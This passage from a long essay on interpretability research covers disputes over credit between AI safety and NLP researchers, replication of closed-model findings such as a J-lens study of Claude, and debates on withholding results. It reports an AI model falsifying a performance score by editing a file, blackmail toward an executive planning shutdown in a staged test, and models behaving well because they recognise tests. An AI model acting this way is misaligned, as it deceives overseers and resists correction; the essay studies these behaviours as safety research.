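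Academic incentives also have well-known faults. Another commenter in that discussion said that researchers exaggerate how original their results are, chase popular topics, and split one piece of work into several papers. Reviewers look for novelty, so a replication that merely confirms a result is hard to publish, though one that contradicts the original has a better chance, as Stander and colleagues showed with the permutation networks.

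Academics also follow money and fashion. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noticed that prospective PhD students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor who wants those students has a reason to offer it. But academics' careers also depend partly on citations, an incentive that forum writers largely lack, so academics notice when someone fails to cite them. A reviewer who knows the earlier work can insist that a new paper cite it.

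### The charge of reinvention

In a 2023 forum post, MIT researcher Stephen Casper accused interpretability researchers in the AI safety community of isolating themselves from the rest of the field and of reinventing, reframing or renaming several existing lines of research. He had co-written a survey of interpretability that covered 21 kinds of work. Only one was about circuits, and safety researchers had contributed a significant part of the work in only four. He had also often heard people in the community advise beginners to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

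Casper's most detailed example was superposition, which leaves many neurons responding to several unrelated features. The Circuits researchers called these neurons "polysemantic", but machine learning researchers had been studying much the same problem as "entanglement" since at least 2012, and had written enough about it to fill a survey. In 2016, Arora and colleagues had even used similar terms, describing words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their representations as being in "superposition". Casper thought early articles by Olah and colleagues had barely engaged with this research, but acknowledged that a later paper from the community did much better.

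Casper made a similar argument about deception. He considered finding a deceptive model to be almost the same technical problem as finding a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. There was already a large literature on trojans.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history helps explain how this happened. The Circuits approach was new for image models, but NLP researchers had already spent years studying the neurons, attention heads and representations of language models.

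Others besides the Circuits researchers also overlooked that work. Machine learning as a whole treated images as its central problem at the time. In an earlier analysis, Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Newcomers then missed the same work because popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

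When mechanistic papers began appearing at conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one paper for ignoring about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

The isolation probably did the most damage to the use of baselines. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that, without careful experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They responded with control experiments and simpler probes. The standard scores for sparse autoencoders had a very similar weakness, but Heap and colleagues did not demonstrate it until 2025. Researchers who had taken part in the arguments about probing would have been more likely to insist on always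 including a comparison with a random network.

### Two cases of missing credit

Activation patching is the most familiar example of a misattributed method. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited it to that year's ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, which used patching to help edit facts stored in a language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

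Nanda's guide also classified activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but the ROME paper as something else. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that "mechanistic" had come to describe who did the research more than how they did it. The mistake supports only part of Casper's charge, because Nanda credited a paper he placed outside mechanistic interpretability and so was hardly claiming the invention for his own community. The harm was that anyone who learned the field from his guide would date its main causal method two years too late.

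The second case is causal scrubbing, the test that Redwood Research published on the forums in 2022. It resembles causal abstraction, on which Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others had been publishing research since 2020. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a simple model of how a network might solve a task, matches the model's variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing those parts has the effects the model predicts.

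Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component stores the sum of the first two. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6.

| Test | Where the component's new value comes from | Sum it should store | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Causal scrubbing | (0, 3, 8) | 3, as before | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Both tests move a value from one run to another and compare the result with a hypothesis about what the component computes. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change in a particular way in the causal abstraction test but stay the same in causal scrubbing, because there the hypothesis treats the two inputs as equivalent for that component. If the network ignores the component, the hypothesis fails the causal abstraction test at once, since the output remains 6. It would pass this step of causal scrubbing, which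 would catch the error only when it also replaced the parts of the network that the hypothesis calls irrelevant.

A reader commented on Casper's post that causal scrubbing resembled Geiger's work. One of its developers replied that the team had known Geiger's work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. They hoped to fix this in a forthcoming arXiv paper.

If that account is right, the team did not reinvent causal abstraction out of ignorance. Still, the two methods are similar enough that readers needed the citation to compare them, and a conference reviewer who knew the earlier papers would probably have asked for it. Geiger and his colleagues also had more to lose from the omission, because citations matter much more to academics than to someone writing for a forum.

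Both cases involve careless attribution, which makes wasted work more likely because the next researcher cannot find what already exists, though neither case shows that anyone spent months repeating existing work.

Several commenters on Casper's post thought he had overstated the overlap. He had argued that explaining a circuit amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification. One thought this was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another objected to treating deception as a kind of trojan. A trojan makes a model behave very differently when its trigger appears, but a deceptive model need not behave noticeably differently, so a method that looks for sudden changes could miss it.

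A third commenter argued that reinvention is itself valuable. This is partly right, because a new description of an old problem can suggest new experiments. *Toy Models of Superposition* led to much research that the literature on entanglement had not produced. But researchers can reframe an idea and still cite the people who had it first.

Separation might also benefit the field as a whole, because groups that don't read each other's work make less correlated bets and are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Casper drew the opposite conclusion from the same principle. He thought the safety community's bets were too similar, because its members were closely connected and concentrated on a few approaches, and he expected outside ideas to make them more varied. The rush into sparse autoencoders that began later that year suggests he was right. Having two separate communities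 protects somewhat against error, but not much if everyone in one of them is working on the same thing.

Casper found the community too inward-looking, and eight of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* similarly described AI safety as too insular. Only two of the eight were thinking mainly of academia. Others were thinking of the field's relations with AI ethics or the social sciences, or of its off-putting jargon.

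### Should safety researchers write for academics?

In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) urged safety researchers outside academia to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. He argued that they were failing to reach people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise, at a time when machine learning researchers were becoming much more interested in safety. He added that anyone who couldn't write such papers could learn to, or hire someone to help.

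Krueger concluded from their answers that incentives were the problem and that funders should require "legible outputs". He also offered a more cynical explanation, that not publishing is "a really good way to create a moat around your research". Anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to you first, he argued, and more skilled competitors are less likely to make your work obsolete.

The moat argument met the most resistance. Readers pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access. One suggested the simpler explanation that writing for academics is boring and frustrating, so people persuade themselves it isn't worth the effort. Krueger answered that their behaviour created a moat, though he was not accusing anyone of building one deliberately.

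The argument is weak for a clear, public forum post but much stronger for results that never leave a private chat, or for posts that only insiders can understand. One commenter showed forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author. Others said that without more code and mathematics they couldn't tell whether the work was wrong, or even what it meant.

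Credentials affect who gets a hearing in other fields too. *Communication or Credentialing*, an LSE essay on academic publishing in general, describes a journal article as the "baseline price of admission" to a discussion in which the author then has to make the case again.

The most serious objection came from a full-time alignment researcher with an interest in neuroscience, who argued that getting work into a machine learning conference could halve the amount of real research that some people do, or do more harm if it changed which problems they chose. This researcher had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years, but wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed them directly, and felt sure that more of them knew the ideas as a result. Publishing a paper doesn't guarantee readers either, as some authors had told this researcher that nobody except their collaborators and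 referees seemed to have read their paper closely before.

Another participant, who writes both papers and forum posts, replied that few people make that much effort to reach outsiders. Most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. This participant also thought researchers could easily mistake their work for progress when a referee would quickly show them that someone had already done it.

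Krueger's case is stronger for mechanistic interpretability than for alignment research in general. Some alignment work has no natural academic audience, and the researcher interested in neuroscience had nothing suited to a machine learning conference. An explanation of a circuit in GPT-2 did have an academic audience in 2023, since ACL had an interpretability track and BlackboxNLP was inviting submissions. A paper at either venue would have reached the people who could say whether the idea was new.

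Several people on both sides could accept posting a preprint as a compromise. Readers recognise preprints and can cite them. Posting one takes much less time than peer review, but the author gets less feedback. The commenters also disagreed about how readily arXiv's moderators would accept a lightly edited forum post.

One reader later returned to the post and wrote that practice had moved significantly in Krueger's direction over the previous two years. The number of submissions to the field's workshops also supports this, although nothing shows that his post caused the change.

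### Dividing the work

Researchers who read and cite each other still duplicate work. David Bau, who leads an interpretability group at Northeastern University, says in the university's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models* that each lab opens up every new AI model and looks at "the same basic things over and over again". Several papers then reach very similar conclusions. Bau is describing established research labs, so better contact between the safety and academic communities would not be enough to stop the duplication.

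The study by Lee and colleagues shows how crowded a new topic can become. They studied how a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, recognises that it has found the solution. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, then took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and correctly marked as solved. When they switched off just three attention heads, the model failed to recognise almost all of its correct answers. In a larger reasoning model, they had to switch off 351 heads, and the model usually went on to correct its mistake.

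Lee and colleagues cite two other groups that did related work at about the same time, and say that their own results agree with both. One group found that a reasoning model's activations indicate when it has reached a solution. The other found directions in a model's activations that control behaviours such as self-correction. The overlap had some value because agreement between separate teams makes all three results more credible, and Lee and colleagues studied the mechanism in more detail. But teams that learn of each other's work only when the papers appear can't plan complementary experiments.

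Bau's answer is ARBOR, short for Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research. Participants discuss reasoning models on public boards on the code-sharing site GitHub before they have a finished paper. Anyone can join, whether from a university or a company. They can use software from the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project Bau leads to help researchers examine the internals of large models. Early discussions covered deceptive behaviour and how models check their answers and backtrack. Bau does not expect every project to become public. He thinks open collaboration suits the basic questions that every lab would otherwise investigate separately.

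Researchers who take part in ARBOR give up some of the advantage of being first. If a PhD student posts a promising half-finished result, a larger group may complete it. But a dated public post is evidence of who had the idea, and the organisers want the discussions to lead to published papers, so participants can still hope for academic credit.

The only figure for ARBOR's uptake comes from its launch, when Northeastern University reported that more than 30 people had taken part, some of them in international collaborations. That is a respectable start, but small compared with the hundreds of papers that researchers now submit to the field's main workshop. Nobody appears to have published a later count or a list of papers that began on the boards, so it is impossible to say whether ARBOR has reduced duplication.

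Lists of open problems require less from people. Nanda posted one with 200 suggestions for newcomers at the end of 2022. The review by Sharkey and colleagues, which Apollo Research compiled for the funder Schmidt Sciences, is a more collective effort. It covers problems with the field's methods, problems in applying them, and social and political questions about their use. Casper co-wrote it with some of the people he had criticised, and with Geiger, Bau and Mor Geva from academic interpretability. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the review in September 2025 after peer review, according to its later version.

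A list like this can point newcomers to problems that experienced researchers consider important, and grant applicants can cite it. It does not show who is already working on each problem, so two students may still pick the same one. Apparently no one has counted how many projects started from the review. One agreed list could also make the field's research directions even more similar, though this one is broad enough that the risk seems small.

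Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an online map of AI safety research, lists work people have already done, including papers from Bau's university group, Sharkey, and researchers at the non-profit Timaeus. Someone who checks it before starting a project may avoid repeating a finished study, but not one still under way.

Workshops can fill that gap because people talk about unfinished work there. At the 2025 New England workshop, Merck learned that another team had found particular tokens, often punctuation such as an opening parenthesis, at which a model's chance of reaching the right answer changed sharply. Merck had been studying a related question but had measured the effect of whole sentences, so the results were not directly comparable. If they had talked before their experiments, they could have used the same units.

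### How far the two communities have merged

The workshops have also brought former rivals together. Lawrence Chan, the first author of the causal scrubbing post, and Geiger, whose work the post had failed to cite, were both organisers of the ICML 2024 workshop, as were Geva and Nanda. Bau and MIT's Max Tegmark were among the organisers of the New England series, which began after an invitation-only meeting at MIT in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe noticed that speakers at such meetings often included people who had worked on NLP interpretability for years.

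Some researchers had taken part in both communities even earlier. In 2023, Nanda joined a BlackboxNLP panel on the divide between them, and he published his correction of the Othello result at the same workshop, with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. By the end of 2025, each community's main workshop included people or topics from the other.

The methods have mixed as well. To find their three attention heads, Lee and colleagues adapted a "composition score" that Anthropic had used in its first paper on transformer circuits. For two components with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the score is

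‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ measures the overall size of a matrix. A high score means that the output of one component lines up well with what the other reads, so the two probably communicate. Merullo and colleagues had also used it in a paper at NeurIPS in 2024. A formula that first appeared on a company website is now an ordinary tool for university researchers, and they cite where it came from.

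The shared name is weaker evidence because it has several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four in use by 2024. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two define the term by research community. One covers work by the community that grew up around Anthropic and the forums, and the other covers all interpretability research. An NLP researcher can therefore adopt the label without changing methods or colleagues.

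In 2024, NLP researchers still made more use of linguistics and automata theory (the mathematics of simple abstract machines), while mechanistic interpretability researchers paid more attention to circuits and to how abilities emerge during training. These differences are useful, and neither group needs to give up its interests to read the other's papers.

By 2026, the two communities shared organisers, authors and many methods, so it no longer makes sense to call them separate fields. It is less clear whether they now cite each other properly, because the citation graph in *From Insights to Actions* stops too early to show this and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis for later years. Many newcomers also arrived after the dispute, and those who learn the field from a reading list that begins in 2021 can unknowingly repeat the old mistake.

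## Closed models, replication and trust

Outsiders could correct the Othello result and question the permutation circuits because they could download or retrain the models. But some of the field's most publicised results concern closed models, whose weights only the developer can examine. People outside the company cannot repeat these findings, so they have to decide how far to believe them.

### What an outsider needs

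Fully checking a claim about a network's internals requires the study's text, code and data, the model's weights, and any analysis tools the researchers trained, such as a sparse autoencoder.

| Missing item | What an outsider can no longer check |
|---|---|
| Full text | Which experiments the researchers ran and which other explanations they ruled out |
| Code | Whether a bug or an unreported choice produced the result |
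| Data | Whether the result holds beyond the published examples, and whether a failed repeat is due to different prompts |
| Trained analysis tools | Whether a particular latent responds to what the researchers say it does |
| Model weights | Anything about the internals of that model |

Access to the weights matters most for replicating interpretability research on closed models. Anthropic's customers can test many claims about Claude's behaviour by sending it prompts and reading the answers, but they can't read its activations, patch them, or run a null baseline on a copy with random weights. Publishing the analysis tools would not solve this, because a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude's activations is useless without activations to put into it.

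When the weights are public, a determined outsider can often replace whatever else is missing by rewriting the code, collecting new prompts and training new tools. This takes time and money, and a failed replication is harder to interpret because any of the replacements could have caused it.

Lan and colleagues argue that people who might use interpretability in medicine or autonomous systems hold back because they cannot certify that its findings are valid. They also believe that leading experts check their own work rigorously before publishing. That may be true, but outsiders have to trust that it is when the model is closed.

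### A result about Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised systems share information through a common channel, and that people can report only what enters it.

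To find these representations, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer, a transformer holds an activation h for each token. Later layers turn h into a final activation, and a fixed matrix W_U converts that into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The J-lens measures how a small change in h affects the final activation, averaged over many texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

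Here ℓ is the layer, t is the token's position, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale it, apply W_U and list the tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J_ℓ.

The averaging is essential. Suppose one direction in the activations represents spiders, and researchers strengthen it slightly in ten texts. In four of them, the score for "spider" rises by one point. In another, a question about how many legs a spider has, the score for "eight" rises by one point. Nothing changes in the other five. The average effect is 0.4 for "spider" and 0.1 for "eight", so the J-lens labels the direction "spider", even in the text where its immediate effect is to make the model output "eight".

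Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This is good evidence that Claude uses the representation, since "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In another experiment, they asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part that a few J-lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another item put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%. The method itself produces some of this difference,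 because it selects directions for their effect on the model's output.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for the public, the company released code for the core methods and worked with the website Neuronpedia on an interactive demonstration for open models. It also published invited comments from outside experts. It did not release the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, or of the three other Claude models it used.

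Some results also depend on material that only Anthropic has. Gurnee and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with the version from before its training as an assistant. They also took 10,000 task prompts from the company's training environments and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them.

That training made the model more honest even when nobody interrupted. On 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the trained model, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the original model had no effect. Outsiders could not repeat the test with a different list of words.

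### Repeating the work on open models

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, received a draft before publication. He and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reported the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

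| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while it copies text | Moderate success |
| Looking for distinct bands of layers | Similar pattern, but less clear |
| Tests with several languages and with typing errors | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
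| Factual questions that take two steps | Swapping the final answer always did better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step questions are the most revealing. To complete "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", the model might first compute "France" and then use it to find "Paris". Or it might compute in parallel that the answer is related to France and that it must be a capital, and add the two together. There would then be no separate intermediate step, and the "France" direction would affect the answer only because it resembles the "Paris" direction.

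In Claude, swapping the country in the middle layers had a larger effect than swapping the capital, which is evidence that the model reasons in two steps. In Qwen, swapping the capital had the larger effect. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs like France and Paris. He may be right, but his replication did not rule out the simpler explanation that the experiments on Claude had made unlikely.

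He also judged the word-association results generously. His dataset allowed only one correct answer to each question, and when he looked at examples by hand, relevant words ranked much higher than the scores suggested. If the team had decided beforehand what would count as a success, readers would not have to rely on his judgement.

The replication required few resources. The team averaged over 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and Nanda reports that a coding agent, given the paper, did the work "pretty well". Fitting a lens to four prompts for a much larger open model, with 397 billion parameters, took about an hour on eight powerful processors.

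Other people quickly adopted the tool. Four days after the paper appeared, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that Neuronpedia's demonstration worked with 12 models and that lenses were available for 36. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides a lens for an open model with about 950 billion parameters. However, fitting a lens to a model does not show that the model uses what the lens displays.

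That requires experiments like the swaps, which fewer people have repeated. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, describes its test on a model with 0.8 billion parameters as a partial reproduction that covers only the readings. A more ambitious project tested four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced five of six main findings, most clearly in the largest model.

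A self-described beginner tested the J-lens on GPT-2 and found that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to produce. This is a poor test of a method meant to find intermediate ideas, because a lens that correctly showed the intermediate idea "spider" would score lower than one that showed the output "eight". But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, where it should have had an advantage. The result gives some reason to doubt that the method works well on small, old models.

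### Why open models cannot settle the question

A successful replication on Qwen shows that the method can work outside Anthropic and makes it less likely that a bug in the company's code produced the original finding. It does not show that Claude works the same way. A failed replication is just as hard to interpret. Nanda suggests that the poetry and arithmetic tests may have failed because Qwen is less capable or because his team made a mistake. The team also had to create new datasets, which he thinks probably caused some of the differences.

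Differences between the models' vocabularies also matter, because the J-lens can only display concepts that have a single token. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each represent a whole phrase. Nanda's team found that some of these, meaning roughly "what does this mean", tended to appear when a sentence was ambiguous. If Claude has a similar representation but no token for it, the J-lens would miss it.

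A replication on another model should therefore change a reader's confidence only moderately. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a claim about Claude has a 50% chance of being right. The reader expects an open model to show the same effect 70% of the time if the claim is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong, because the open model might have the property even if Claude does not. A successful replication raises the reader's confidence to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%, and a failed one lowers it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 33%. The change will be modest whenever the two models could easily differ.

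The value of replicating a result on open models depends on how general the claim is. The paper's title refers to "language models", so results on Qwen and GPT-2 bear directly on its claim. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a less reliable one, or none. But a regulator deciding whether Claude is safe would care more about Claude itself, for example whether it behaves well in a test because it recognises the test. Experiments on an open model can't settle that, because the open model may behave well or badly for different reasons.

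### Open tools and borrowed access

Shared tools have made it much easier to repeat interpretability work on open models. Neuronpedia lets people run experiments in a web browser and share a link to the result. Lin and Chanin describe a tool on the site that shows what an attention head does with any text a user enters, so readers can test for themselves whether the head is an induction head. They also report steady contributions to SAELens, a public library for sparse autoencoders.

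A bug in a shared tool can affect everyone who uses it. The attention tool misnumbered the layers of some Qwen models because only every fourth layer in them uses full attention. The fix reached every user at once, and the site announced it publicly, but anyone who had already written down a layer number from the old version would still need to notice the announcement to correct it.

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Researchers can use it without paying to train their own autoencoders, and few university groups could have afforded to train the whole collection. Everyone who uses it studies the same latents, so one group can directly examine a latent that another has described.

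Anthropic introduced circuit tracing on Claude in 2025, and in May of that year it released a library that applies the method to small open models, with a visual interface on Neuronpedia. Circuit tracing breaks a model's activations into features and draws a graph of how they influence each other as the model responds to a particular prompt. For example, when Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which helps to produce "Austin".

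That August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint report on circuit research. It drew on work with open models and discussed the method's limits. One limit is that the original graphs do not show why an attention head attends to one token rather than another. A report by several organisations is harder to dismiss as advertising for one company's method, though most of the contributors had an interest in the method's success.

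Researchers can also build open versions of closed experiments. In December 2025, one group used Llama 3.3 70B to recreate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective for their auditing exercise. Outsiders can now try their own methods on a similar problem, but they still can't check what happened inside the original model.

Outsiders can sometimes persuade a company to run a test for them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory, commented on drafts of the Claude paper. They pointed out that information enters the workspace in human brains abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way, and suggested testing for this in Claude. They also suggested asking the model to do two things at once. Dehaene and colleagues report that later drafts included new analyses of both. With ambiguous input, the middle layers quickly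 settled on one interpretation. Claude was moderately worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind.

This lets a few experts influence what Anthropic tests, but the company still decides which requests to accept, runs the experiments and reports the results.

### Groups devoted to replication

Most people who repeat a study do it once, out of interest, and may not publish it properly. One researcher repeated a well-known study of how narrow training can make a model broadly harmful, after removing one type of example from the data. The effect persisted, but the researcher reported the result only in a Twitter comment.

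Second Look Research wants to make replication more systematic. Lan and colleagues say it aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. It ran a fellowship for this work in summer 2026. Its organisers say many of the most interesting results came from repeating old experiments on newer or more capable models. For example, Google's findings on how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning still held for models such as GPT-5.5.

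GPT-5.5 is a closed model, but this replication was possible because the experiments studied text the model produced. A similar check on its activations would need OpenAI's help. The group's approach therefore suits behavioural research on the newest commercial models better than mechanistic interpretability research, which the group can repeat only on open models. The group has not yet published enough replications of mechanistic work to show how often such results replicate.

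Second Look's organisers have also proposed rerunning important safety papers whenever a company releases a major new model. They think one well-placed researcher with enough funding could do this. For interpretability papers, that person would probably have to work at the company or have its permission to examine the model.

### What companies say about their results

Anthropic has several reasons to want interpretability to look promising. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) that the company would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that need to explain their decisions. He also used interpretability to argue for rules on disclosing safety practices, controls on chip exports to China, and more researchers joining the field, including at Anthropic. This does not make the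 company's findings wrong, but those findings support its products, recruitment and political positions.

Amodei wrote that recent progress had made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years there would be a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

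He acknowledged that much remained to be done. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, and had done so by hand. He also thought the practice was too undeveloped for governments to require it. His claims were about the direction of progress, so the limits of the methods at the time do not show that he was wrong.

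Casper was much more sceptical. In May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published its study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, he posted predictions about it. He was almost certain that the researchers would present features that looked meaningful and adjust them to change the model's behaviour. He thought it unlikely that they would use the features for demanding practical tasks, such as finding and fixing a previously unknown flaw. Afterwards he wrote that the study fell short of even his expectations, and he worried that such research did more for the company's image than for safety.

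Casper judged his own predictions, and a single paper is a weak test of a research programme. Still, his doubts about practical use look well founded after sparse autoencoders did disappointingly in comparisons with simpler methods in 2025. His suspicion about motives is harder to support, since Google DeepMind published its own negative results that year. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the earlier tools disappointed in practice but describes the field as "starting to feel exciting again".

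Anthropic's public summary of the 2026 study of Claude stated one finding more strongly than the paper did. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The concept still appeared in the J-lens readings, often with the word "damn". They tentatively interpreted the word as a sign that the model was monitoring itself, but acknowledged that the instruction might have produced it whether or not the model had failed to comply. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails" and left out the other explanation.

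Companies also cite findings like these as evidence that their products are safe. Developers publish system cards that describe how they tested a model before release, and Anthropic's have included interpretability results. The public summary of the workspace study describes an example from the company's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered the false numbers. Anyone with the transcript could confirm that the model falsified the score, but the claim that the J-lens reading reveals the model's intention depends on how reliable the lens is.

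### What a policymaker can infer

An author's reputation is a reasonable guide to competence. Researchers with a long record of careful work probably make fewer elementary mistakes, and they have more to lose if someone exposes one. The threat of exposure is weaker for work on closed models, because outsiders are much less likely to find mistakes.

Policymakers should ask exactly what researchers have made open. Public code lets experts judge a method and try it on other models, and a public demonstration on Qwen provides evidence about Qwen. A company could accurately describe both as open research, but neither lets anyone verify a claim about Claude.

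Peer review can show that independent readers found the reasoning sound and noticed no missing controls, but those readers cannot rerun experiments on a closed model. The outside comments on the Claude paper provided some of the same scrutiny, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing criticism. But the company chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache had a stake in the theory that the paper supported.

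Independent replication is stronger evidence, but its value depends on which claim was replicated, on which model, and by whom. Nanda works for a competitor and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But some of the follow-up work is less independent than it looks, such as Ferreira da Silva's test of J-lens directions, which was done on the same Qwen model at Nanda's suggestion.

A policymaker should also ask whether the method beats a simple alternative. One test, with criteria set in advance, measured how well the J-lens detected when an altered Qwen model was silently following a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference too small to meet the criteria. The lens raised no false alarms on the control data. Nanda considers it clearly useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model, but less useful for confirming it.

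Whether a claim favours the company making it also affects how far it can be trusted. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so, but when Anthropic's researchers suppressed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes did. They concluded that its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. This result is awkward for Anthropic, so commercial bias is an unlikely explanation for it. Nanda objected that suppressing those directions may simply stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, which would affect what it does next.

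Reassuring claims need stronger evidence. If a company reports that it looked inside a model and found no sign of deception, the result is informative only if its method would probably have detected any deception present. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim this for the J-lens, noting that a harmful habit might become automatic and bypass the workspace, or depend on a concept that has no single token. A company could support such a claim by letting an outside team search models for problems that someone else had planted, and reporting how many the team missed. This test would still be an imperfect guide, because planted problems may be easier to find than ones that develop in ordinary training.

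## Withholding results that could speed up AI capabilities

Outsiders can't fully check claims about closed models because they don't have the weights. Some AI safety researchers want to restrict access further by withholding certain interpretability results that could be published. They worry about capability externalities, which occur when safety research unintentionally helps make AI systems more powerful.

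Before 2023, most of the field's work circulated on forums and in private, and some people opposed publishing it partly because they worried it could speed up AI capabilities. This worry has since appeared in the academic literature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, includes capability gains and dual use among the risks of interpretability research.

### The argument for secrecy

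The case for withholding a result rests on four premises:

1. Understanding how networks work makes it easier to build more powerful ones.
2. People who want to build more powerful systems will read the published result and use it.
3. They would not soon have found it themselves.
4. The harm from faster progress is greater than the gain in safety.

Better understanding has often led to better systems, as when advances in biology improved medicine. But most progress in AI has come from trial and error guided by a few general insights, and researchers rarely knew in detail what their networks were doing. Stephen Casper pointed out in 2023 that many techniques for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse.

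Supporters of secrecy reply that interpretability has had little effect on capabilities because it doesn't work very well yet. One researcher estimated that reliably detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. Anyone who could do that could probably design much better models. If so, the field's small effect on capabilities so far is weak evidence about the effect it would have if it succeeded.

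The claim about who will use the results is hard to deny, since far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe. But this imbalance can also be a reason to publish, because if a hundred people work on interpretability and ten thousand on capabilities, a useful paper may speed up interpretability by a much larger proportion than capabilities.

The comparison of harm and benefit is the most disputed premise. Some forum participants argued that safety is the harder problem, so people will use any general insight to improve capabilities first. Another objected that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make models more capable may add little if there are many, while a new way to make them safe could be extremely valuable if there are very few.

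### Two proposals from 2023

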